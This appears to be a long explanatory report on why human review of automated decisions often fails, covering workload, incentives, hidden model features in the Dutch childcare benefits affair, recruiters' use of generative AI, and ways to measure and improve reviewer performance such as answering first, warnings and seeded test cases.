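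The interviews suggest that experience may have made the professionals more confident in their own choices. In the Washington study, previous hiring experience did not help predict people's decisions, though few participants probably had as much as a professional recruiter.

The form of the advice could affect people's judgments in either direction. Two minus signs next to "Female" show a professional what to object to, while a participant who sees only a recommended name has to work out the reason for it. Yet the fair system showed no grades for gender or nationality, and the professionals rejected its advice as often as the other system's. Time may also have mattered, because participants in Washington had four minutes for five résumés, which left little chance to look for a better basis for choosing.

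An employer should test its own recruiters rather than use either 55% or 90% as a forecast for them. It could give some recruiters the software's recommendations, have others judge the same applications without seeing the recommendations, and compare the results.

### Recruiters at work in Denmark

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

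The study covers 58,765 vacancies. Kaya and Bogers calculated a kind of impact ratio by dividing the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men.

The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and searched by themselves, and 0.854 when they looked at the list and then searched for more people. It would have been 0.699 if the software had contacted its own top candidates automatically. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest results.

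However, the recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy. If they tended to skip it for electricians and use it for office staff, the vacancies without AI would have a lower ratio even if the list had no effect, because most electricians in the database are men. The gap between 0.813 and 0.854 is small enough that such a difference in vacancies could explain it.

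A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 among its top candidates and 0.791 among the people they contacted from it. When the same recruiters then searched for more candidates, the ratio among the additional people they contacted was 0.876. So these recruiters corrected part of the software's imbalance, unlike the participants in Washington.

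It isn't clear how they did it. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not, but this would have been difficult with names, photos and gender hidden. The ratio rose as recruiters paid closer attention to candidates, from 0.734 for everyone whose summary they saw to 0.783 for those whose CV they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. Perhaps a full CV showed them that some women were better suited to the job than their position in the list suggested. Recruiters could also look beyond the recommended candidates, which neither of the other experiments allowed.

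Jobindex recruiters also get some feedback, because they can see how many of the people they contact respond positively. Vacancies with a more equal gender ratio had very slightly better response rates, so there was no sign that candidates were less interested when recruiters contacted more women. The study doesn't show who the employers hired.

### What this means for privacy reviewers

None of these experiments tested people who review privacy decisions. The participants were students watching gauges, pilots, citizens and officials judging teachers, and people choosing whom to hire or lend to. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a specialist who checks a product plan or an employee who redacts a personnel file, and any conclusion about privacy review depends on how similar the tasks are.

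The closest parallel is probably the error of omission. A specialist who receives a tool's list of risks for the friend map may examine each one carefully without considering what the list leaves out. The models in PIA-Bench most often missed risks to people's ability to see, correct or challenge their data. If specialists who read such lists also tend to overlook those risks, their review will help least with the risks the tool is most likely to miss.

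A privacy specialist can spend an hour on a case and call the engineer, whereas the students in the cockpit had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge. But the students always had a correct gauge to check, while the specialist may have only a form that the product team filled in incorrectly.

The specialist may also face a question with no agreed answer, such as whether a feature's benefits justify a risk of stalking. The cockpit experiments can't show how software affects such a judgement, because every event in them had a correct response. The interviews with recruiters and bankers may be more relevant. A specialist who puts the employer's interests first might notice the risk and still accept a tool's favourable assessment because the company wants to launch.

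A company could test the omission problem by giving two groups of specialists the same product plans, each with a known privacy risk. One group would also see a tool's assessment that leaves out the risk. If 80% of the specialists without the assessment found the risk and only 50% of the others did, the incomplete assessment would have lowered the detection rate by 30 percentage points. The company could then test whether this gap shrinks when specialists write down their own concerns before seeing the assessment.

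## How workload and incentives turn review into approval

An alert, competent reviewer who is suspicious of the software can still routinely approve bad decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a description of people who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision, "not having the time, context or skills" to judge it. Careful reviewers need their employer to provide time to check, information about the case, authority to change the result, incentives that don't punish disagreement, and feedback about their mistakes. If any of these is missing, more effort from the reviewer may not help.

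### Seventy-two seconds a case

A reviewer who has to close 400 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, if they take no breaks. Cases that take longer leave less time for the rest.

Suppose a first look takes 45 seconds, and an investigation, such as reading an applicant's payslips and telephoning them, takes another ten minutes. The 400 first looks take five hours. The other three hours are enough for 18 investigations. If 40 cases look wrong, the reviewer has to let 22 of them through without investigating them or miss the target.

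| Cases per day | Average time per case | Investigations possible | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 seconds | 40 | 40% |
| 200 | 144 seconds | 33 | 16.5% |
| 400 | 72 seconds | 18 | 4.5% |
| 600 | 48 seconds | 3 | 0.5% |

The last column is also the highest share of results the reviewer can overturn after a proper check, no matter how many are wrong. A manager who sees an override rate of 3% at 400 cases a day may conclude that the software is 97% accurate, when the reviewer ran out of time to check more cases.

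Disagreeing with the tool usually takes more work than agreeing. A loan officer can accept an automated refusal with one click, but to reverse it, the officer may have to find evidence, write a justification and persuade a manager. If agreeing takes one minute and disagreeing takes twelve, each override leaves the officer less time for other cases, which colleagues may have to pick up.

Rare problems are even harder to catch. If 1% of the 400 cases contain a serious error, the reviewer sees about a hundred sound cases for every bad one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After many images without an object, people stop searching sooner and may want stronger evidence before reporting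 one.

This doesn't happen in every task. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people did worse on the type they saw more often. But those participants only had to classify what was in front of them, while a reviewer looking for one wrong entry in a long file has to decide when to stop. If Wolfe's result applies to such files, a more accurate tool makes the reviewer's job harder, because the errors it leaves are rarer.

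### Denials in about a second

The best-known case of very fast review comes from health insurance. It doesn't involve privacy or discrimination, but any organisation could copy the process. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes software that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the US insurer Cigna would pay for. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches.

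Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At 72 seconds per claim, it would have taken 6,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody goes without care because of the reviews, which take place after treatment. The second point is true, but a patient whose claim is denied can still receive the bill. Cigna could also argue that a mismatch between two codes is easy to establish without long study. If so, the software had already decided the claim, and the doctor's signature mainly gave the impression that someone had considered whether the patient needed the treatment.

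### What Dutch benefits staff could not see

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, reviewers lacked information that more time would not have given them. The benefits department of the tax administration began using a risk model in 2013 to choose which claims staff should check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the model in its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The department trained the model on correct and incorrect claims. The model then scored new claims between 0 and 1 using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. The 100 highest-scoring claims each month went to staff.

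Staff knew that the model had selected a claim, but not why. The tax administration confirmed this in writing, and the regulator found that employees couldn't see which indicators had produced the score. They therefore couldn't tell whether to look for a specific problem, such as a wrong address or an inflated bill. Selection could delay a family's payment, and the department usually asked the parents for documents.

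One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The department took nationality from the population register and reduced it to yes or no, counting people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the risk score, although the department's director said it was never enough by itself to produce a high score. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from March 2016 because no records of earlier training existed. The department removed the indicator in October 2018, after finding that it no longer helped to predict errors.

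Staff could see an applicant's nationality, because a foreign applicant's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but they couldn't tell that nationality had helped select the claim for review. A reviewer who already suspected foreign applicants of fraud could easily have taken the selection as independent confirmation of that suspicion.

Even a perfect reviewer couldn't have corrected the bias in which claims the model selected for review. Suppose 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 10% of each group make a mistake on the form. If the model sends 5% of the Dutch claims and 20% of the others for review, selected at random within each group, a perfect reviewer will find mistakes by 50 Dutch parents and 200 non-Dutch parents. All 250 findings are correct, but the model has discriminated by leaving more of the Dutch parents' mistakes unchecked, and the reviewer never sees those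 files.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the model's use of nationality unlawful, because the department could have used a less intrusive method, and discriminatory, because nothing objectively justified it. In November 2021 the authority fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million. The fines also covered keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and using nationality in searches for organised fraud (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The minister accepted the findings and said that non-Dutch applicants should never have had a higher chance of a manual check.

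Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that in August 2021 the Dutch government argued that considering citizenship didn't mean it had used nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rejects this, and the regulator's findings support Amnesty's view. A model that raises the risk score of everyone without Dutch citizenship treats people differently by nationality, even if it treats all other nationalities alike.

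### Rules and targets behind the reviewer

Amnesty International reports that the tax authorities had to show that they recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of fraud detection. An employee therefore contributed to this target by demanding repayment from a family, but not by clearing an honest one.

The rules also gave staff little room to be lenient. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received. If staff had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and then didn't let the parent repay in instalments. Even a careful reviewer who correctly found that a signature was missing could therefore help to bankrupt a family.

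Amnesty International doesn't attribute all of the harm to the model. Harsh laws and separate investigations into organised fraud also harmed tens of thousands of families. Not all of those families were victims of an algorithm, and a better screen for reviewers would not necessarily have saved them.

HIIG found that some German bank employees didn't know whether their system followed fixed rules or used AI, or what its limits were. Nobody in the process had a complete view of how it worked. HIIG warns that such employees may accept recommendations uncritically or distrust them too much. For example, an employee who doesn't know that a score ignores parental leave has no particular reason to ask about it.

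### Permission to disagree in Poland

From 2014, clerks at Polish job centres questioned unemployed people and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned each person to one of three categories. The category determined what help people could get, and those in the third, rated furthest from finding work, could get much less. The clerks had formal authority to change the category.

Clerks overrode the computer's profiling of unemployed people in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Later accounts attributed the low rate to a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

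The figure shows that the power to change a result had almost no effect on what the job centres did. Careful clerks would also have changed very few results if the computer was nearly always right, but 99.4% would be a remarkable success rate for a questionnaire that sorted everyone looking for work into three groups. "Right" is also hard to define when the category affects the help a person receives.

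Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because the legal basis for collecting the data should have been in a statute. The government abandoned the scheme the following year. An unemployed person could not have learned from the ruling whether the clerk had ever considered changing their category.

### When a wrong override costs more than a wrong approval

Fear of supervisors can be perfectly rational. Suppose a loan officer who wrongly follows the score receives one unit of blame, because everyone else would have followed it too. An officer who overrides the score and turns out to be wrong receives ten. If *q* is the chance that the score is wrong, following it carries an expected blame of *q*, and overriding it carries 10(1 − *q*). Overriding is the safer choice for the officer only when

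10(1 − *q*) < *q*,

which means that *q* must be above about 91%. An officer who is 80% sure that the software has made a mistake will protect their career by agreeing with it. This doesn't require any automation bias, since the officer has judged the case correctly.

Incentives can also push officers to override the score too often. To show a regulator that its officers have real authority, a bank might measure how often they depart from the score, and an officer with a low rate may then start reversing sound decisions. Penalties aren't always needed to make people follow a system, either. The recruiters and bankers interviewed for the Joint Research Centre put their employer's interests first and went along with a system they might have thought unfair, without the threat of a penalty.

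Feedback could correct some of this, but reviewers mostly hear about one kind of mistake. A bank notices when a borrower defaults, but not when a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose loan officers confirm 1,000 wrong refusals in a year, 50 of the applicants appeal, and 25 win. The officers then learn of only 2.5% of these mistakes and may believe they hardly make any.

In the Netherlands, even the people affected had trouble reporting errors. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong often received no answer. Without an answer, they couldn't supply the evidence that would have shown the reviewer's mistake.

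Past reviews may also have shaped the model. The minister told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the citizenship indicator came from findings in earlier checks. If staff had checked foreign applicants more often, they would have found more errors among them, as in the example of the perfect reviewer. Those findings would then have seemed to justify checking foreign applicants even more.

### Decisions that software frames in advance

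The tools discussed so far give the reviewer a score or recommendation to accept or reject. Generative AI can influence a decision without recommending anything. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who recruit staff in the United States and already used generative AI. Most of them felt firmly in control. One said that their company didn't use AI to make "any, like, real decisions in hiring".

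The same recruiter said the company prepared for those decisions by having Google's Gemini transcribe a conversation with the hiring manager. Gemini then drew up themes, interview questions and a rubric, the list of criteria on which interviewers score each candidate. The result needed little further work from the recruiters. They once used a rubric without noticing that its seventh item had nothing to do with the job, and the mistake distorted the ranking of candidates.

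Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, and one of them is "experience in a fast-growing company", which the manager never asked for. A candidate who scores 8 out of 10 on each of the other nine items and 0 on this one gets 72 out of 100. A slightly weaker candidate who scores 7 on each of the nine and 10 on this one gets 73. The weaker candidate gets the job, even though the interviewers chose every score themselves and no software recommended anyone.

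AI also shaped what the decision-makers read. Another recruiter gave the hiring manager AI summaries of interviews. Full transcripts were available, but people very rarely opened them. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, a manager can read the summary carefully and still not know about that answer. The friend map had the same problem when the specialist saw only a summary of the questionnaire.

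Surati and colleagues call the software an "invisible architect" and point out that legal protections against automated decisions may not cover this kind of influence. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision. These recruiters did take part, although software had written the criteria and selected much of the evidence.

Many of the recruiters also had little say over whether to use the tools. Some employers had made AI use a corporate goal, and applicants were sending more applications, often polished with AI. Several recruiters no longer trusted well-written résumés and relied instead on "gut instinct" or a candidate's fit with the company's culture. Their own judgment therefore had the most influence on the assessments that are hardest to check for bias.

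Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 people about their work, so the study can't show how often AI changed who got a job. They contacted 560 people, and the few who agreed to talk may be unusual. The interviews are still informative where the same person claimed control and then described giving it up. One recruiter "almost blindly" advanced candidates whom a bot had approved, but still felt in control because she was "the responsible one".

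### Skills that reviewers stop using

When software closes the routine cases, people see only the exceptions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to handle anything unusual. Unusual cases require more skill than routine ones, but the operator no longer does the routine work that maintained that skill.

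Suppose a privacy team used to review 1,000 product changes a year, 50 of them difficult. After automation, it reviews only the 50. Experienced reviewers may do well at first, because they can spend longer on each case and already know what an ordinary product looks like. A new reviewer learns from only 50 difficult cases a year and has little to compare them with, so they are less likely to notice when the software wrongly describes a product as ordinary.

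Junior recruiters told Surati and colleagues about similar worries. One was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she didn't want to end up unable to do her job without it. Another used AI to write technical interview questions and admitted that she would have learned much more from proper training, since she was "just reading from a prompter". Others had gained skills. One recruiter learned to write spreadsheet formulas because ChatGPT explained why hers didn't work. The difference may be that she went on to use the formulas herself.

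*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The result is still a warning for an employer that relies on staff to take over when the software fails.

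### Taking the blame for the system

When a decision goes wrong, the reviewer's name is on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened.

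One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, made fatal errors. Accounts that cover only the pilots' errors leave out how automation had changed their training and the information the aircraft gave them. Elish argues that responsibility tends to fall on operators even when control has moved elsewhere, though she doesn't claim that they are never at fault.

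A loan officer with 72 seconds per file is in much the same position. If a newspaper reports that the bank refused a creditworthy applicant, the bank can say that an officer reviewed the case and made a mistake. It may then retrain or dismiss the officer and leave the target of 400 cases unchanged.

Blame sometimes reaches people above the reviewer. The entire Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits affair. But that took years of work by parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament, and most wrong refusals will never attract such attention.

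### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on criminal risk scores with Yiling Chen, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that, by assuming people can, the policies give governments a reason to adopt systems that would otherwise look too dangerous. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty model by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

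Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its reviewers can oversee the algorithm properly. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan.

The obvious objection to removing the reviewer is that it eliminates the last chance to correct an individual case. The parents on parental leave got their mortgage application considered because a caseworker listened. An agency's published evidence that its model works well on average would not have helped them. Even a hurried reviewer sometimes notices that a file belongs to the wrong person.

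Both arguments can be right, because one is about whether to keep the reviewers and the other is about whether to adopt the system. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 200 benefit claims a year. A new system would wrongly refuse 500, and its reviewers would catch 10% of those. Once the system is running, the reviewers prevent 50 wrong refusals a year, so dismissing the reviewers would be cruel. But if the agency adopted the system only because it could promise human review, that promise led to an increase in wrong refusals from 200 to 450. The agency should keep the reviewers, but it shouldn't count them as a reason to use the system until it knows how many errors they catch.

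In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter to the minister responsible for the tax administration, the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, noted that the administration was using more than 100 automated selection tools. For more than half of them, the reasons for the selection criteria were based on general experience or were undocumented. Some tools had no human involvement, or the administration didn't know whether they had any. The law doesn't always require human involvement at the selection stage, for instance when being selected has no significant consequences.

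The regulator told the administration to test the tools, including whether their criteria were justified and whether anyone regularly checked them for discrimination. It also wanted meaningful human involvement before selection had significant effects on anyone. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) calls the resulting plan a solid basis but says its success depends on how the administration carries it out. The administration aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to repair any faults after that.

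## Ways to keep human review effective, and how to measure it

Most proposals for better review change what reviewers see, when they see it, or what they have to write down. Employers like them because changing a screen costs less than hiring more staff. Researchers have tested several, mostly on students and people recruited online, with modest results. Some made people reject more of the tool's wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and one mainly made people feel they had done well.

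### Answering before the machine does

If reviewers anchor on the software's answer, an employer can hide it until the reviewers have recorded their own. For example, a loan officer would read the payslips, enter a 10% risk of default, and only then see the software's estimate of 30%. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term that also covers making people wait for the software's advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made a suggestion for each meal and was right three times out of four. The researchers compared people who worked without AI, people who saw suggestions with explanations, and people who used a forcing design.

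| | No AI | Suggestions with explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall, it made almost no difference. The figures imply that it raised the success rate by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice in this experiment. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a privacy team if approving a dangerous map does far more harm than delaying a safe one.

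The pattern was similar among experts. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight had to record a diagnosis first. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who answered first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. With so few radiologists, the four-point gain could easily be due to chance. Even if both differences are real, answering first would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that is wrong more than a third of the time, and this one was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

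The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI afterward, changing only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than either group, so they would probably have done better by changing more. People who have recorded an answer may feel bound to it, in which case this design leads them to anchor on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

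Other experiments with forcing have had mixed results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes one by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people and AI performed better together when people answered first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

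Answering first also gives up much of the time the software was meant to save, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case. A privacy team could reserve this step for severe cases and a random sample of the others. In the *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) experiment, participants recorded an answer and their confidence before and after seeing an AI's advice. A company that did the same in its sampled cases could measure how often its reviewers abandon a correct answer after seeing the tool's.

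### Explanations that are quicker to check than the case

Explaining why the software reached its result should help a reviewer find mistakes, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites evidence that explanations lead users to overestimate how often a model is right.

Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made judgements about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with about 76% of the online recruits' answers. Wrong advice misled people whether it came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages.

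*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* reports five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A list of the weights in a credit score doesn't meet this condition, because a loan officer would have to redo the assessment to find the mistake. If the explanation is instead that the score fell because of a missed payment on 3 March, with a link to the bank statement, the officer can check it by opening the statement.

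Even a good explanation covers only what the software found, so it won't help a specialist notice that the friend map's list leaves out teenagers.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

Under the AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, and the simplest way to remind them is a message on the screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such messages in three experiments. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue samples showed more dark or light cells, which most people could do easily. A simulated AI gave advice that was always wrong for one type of sample.

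In the first experiment, people told in writing that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13% of those samples, compared with 20% for people told it was right 80% of the time and 29% for people told nothing about its accuracy. The difference between the two phrasings was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors from about 30% to 17%.

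The third experiment repeated the general warning, but this time it had almost no effect while the AI was giving advice. People who saw the warning got 32% of those samples wrong, compared with 35% for people who didn't and 4% for a group that never saw the AI's advice. The researchers then switched the AI off, and some people kept making its mistake. Those who had seen the warning got 15% of answers wrong, compared with 24% for those who hadn't and 6% for the group without AI. The warning may therefore do more to stop people from learning a bias than to stop them from following biased advice.

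The 2023 personnel selection experiment *Check the box!* tested a warning on a task closer to compliance work. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the more detailed pages. One group read that such systems make errors and that participants should check for them. Another read that Article 22 of the GDPR made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

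For the first job, the group with the error warning visited the most detailed pages about applicants' backgrounds an average of 15 times, compared with 8 times for the group with neither message. They chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five, compared with 4.10. For the second job, the averages were 4.39 and 4.46. Neither difference in the number of suitable applicants chosen was significant, but the warned group rated their own decisions more highly. The group with the responsibility message felt more responsible but didn't check more or choose better than the others.

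All the groups chose more than four suitable applicants out of five, so there was little room for improvement. People who checked more tended to choose better, so a warning might help on a harder task if it led to enough extra checking in the right places.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the automation had failed to announce. Such training might therefore do little about the risks that a privacy tool misses.

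### Showing reviewers the system's bias

A more specific warning tells the reviewer which group the system disadvantages and by how much. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 48 people in the United States, who decided whether to grant parole to candidates described in short profiles with photographs. Each person decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

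Daish and colleagues calculated each participant's gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates. The gap averaged 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with AI, and 11.1 with AI and the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it. Participants found the version with the chart harder to use.

The number of cases could explain the shrinking gap. Someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time might, by luck, get three of four Black candidates right and two of four white ones, a gap of 25 points. Across many such people, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points with 8 cases, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. The gaps in the study were no larger than these averages in any condition. The number of cases evidently does matter, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand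 that it would not.

The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. This result is harder to dismiss, although the share is a very rough estimate for anyone who refused parole only two or three times in eight cases. The researchers also generated the charts at random, so participants couldn't have used them to work out which recommendations were wrong. A fairer test would use the same number of cases in each condition and charts that described a real bias.

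An employer that measures bias in its own reviewers can make the same mistake, because a recruiter who has handled only eight applications will almost always appear to favour someone.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of faulty cases and their misses are unrelated, only 16% of faulty cases get past both. But if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has approved the case, and therefore catches only 10% of the faulty cases the first one missed, 36% get through, which is little better than the 40% a single reviewer would miss. Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound cases, and one flag is enough to stop a case, two independent reviewers will stop nearly 10% of sound cases.

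The pairs in the cockpit experiment made as many errors as people working alone, but teams may do better when they discuss a case. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, cites research in which groups using AI made better and fairer decisions than individuals. It suggests that teamwork may have helped the algorithm it tested succeed, although it couldn't compare teams with individuals directly.

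The two people in the cockpit watched the same instruments, while members of a team may know different things about a family. For the friend map, a second specialist adds little by reading the same summary, but could find the mistake in the questionnaire by asking an engineer what data reaches the server.

### Reasons for agreeing

Many systems require reviewers to give a written reason only when they override the tool, which makes agreeing easier. An employer can reduce this difference in effort by asking for a reason either way.

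There is little evidence that holding reviewers accountable improves their decisions. In *Check the box!*, participants who expected to explain themselves did no better, but they expected to do so only once, at the end. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable, but found no significant effect. However, in a separate experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

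If a reason takes one minute to write, 400 cases a day would add almost seven hours of work, so the employer has to reduce the caseload or ask for reasons on only a sample of cases. Reviewers can also paste the same sentence into every file or have a language model write it. Narrow questions, such as when the missed payment was due and which document shows it was missed, are harder to avoid. Reviewers have to open the bank statement to answer them, and an auditor can check the answers in seconds.

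### Seeded test cases

An employer can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding cases with known answers, called seeded test cases, to the review queue. Similarly, airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts.

The set of seeded cases should include sound cases as well as faulty ones that the tool has approved. Some of the faults should be omissions, such as a list of risks that leaves out those to teenagers. The cases have to look real, and the company must stop them before they affect anyone. Reviewers should know that the company uses seeded cases, but not which cases are seeded.

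Suppose a reviewer who can't see the tool's verdict flags 70% of the faulty cases and 10% of the sound ones. When shown that the tool has approved each case, the same reviewer flags only 40% of the faulty cases and 3% of the sound ones. The reviewer might have become worse at recognising faults, or just less willing to object. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure these two effects separately.

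In this theory, each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions form two bell curves, one for sound cases and another further up the scale for faulty cases. The reviewer's sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The reviewer flags every case above some threshold, and the criterion, *c*, is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards approval.

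If *H* is the share of faulty cases flagged and *F* the share of sound cases flagged, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For 70% the position is 0.52, and for 10% it is −1.28, so *d*′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.81 before rounding.

| | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | *d*′ | *c* |
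|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's approval hidden | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Tool's approval shown | 40% | 3% | 1.63 | 1.07 |

The reviewer's ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones has barely changed, but they have become much more willing to approve. With a *d*′ of 1.63, they would still catch about 64% of the faulty cases if they went back to flagging 10% of the sound ones. Most of the 30-point drop therefore comes from deference. A course on recognising privacy risks would address the smaller part of the problem, so the company would do better to hide the tool's approval or stop penalising reviewers for objecting.

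The company needs a fair number of cases to draw this conclusion. With 50 faulty and 100 sound cases in each condition, the change in *c* would be much larger than chance could easily explain, while the change in *d*′ could well be noise. One reviewer receiving eight seeded cases a day would need almost 38 working days to review all 300, so it makes sense to combine a team's results.

Seeding cases with faults can also change how reviewers behave. If real faults are rare, adding seeded ones may make reviewers search longer, as Wolfe's experiments with rare objects suggest. This helps while the seeding continues, but the results will overstate how well reviewers do without it. If the company rewards reviewers only for catching seeded faults, they can earn the reward by flagging everything, so the company has to count false alarms too. The method doesn't work for contested questions, such as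 whether a feature justifies some risk of stalking.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. One reviewer overrides 80 of the wrong results and 20 of the right ones. Another overrides 10 of the wrong results and 90 of the right ones, which is what someone choosing 100 cases at random would do on average. Both have an override rate of 10%.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An employer can't measure either from an override rate alone, because it doesn't include which advice was correct. A fall in the rate could result from reviewers seeing the tool's approval or from an improvement in the tool. In the signal detection example, if 5% of cases are faulty, the reviewer flags 13% of all cases when the tool's approval is hidden and about 5% when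 it is visible.

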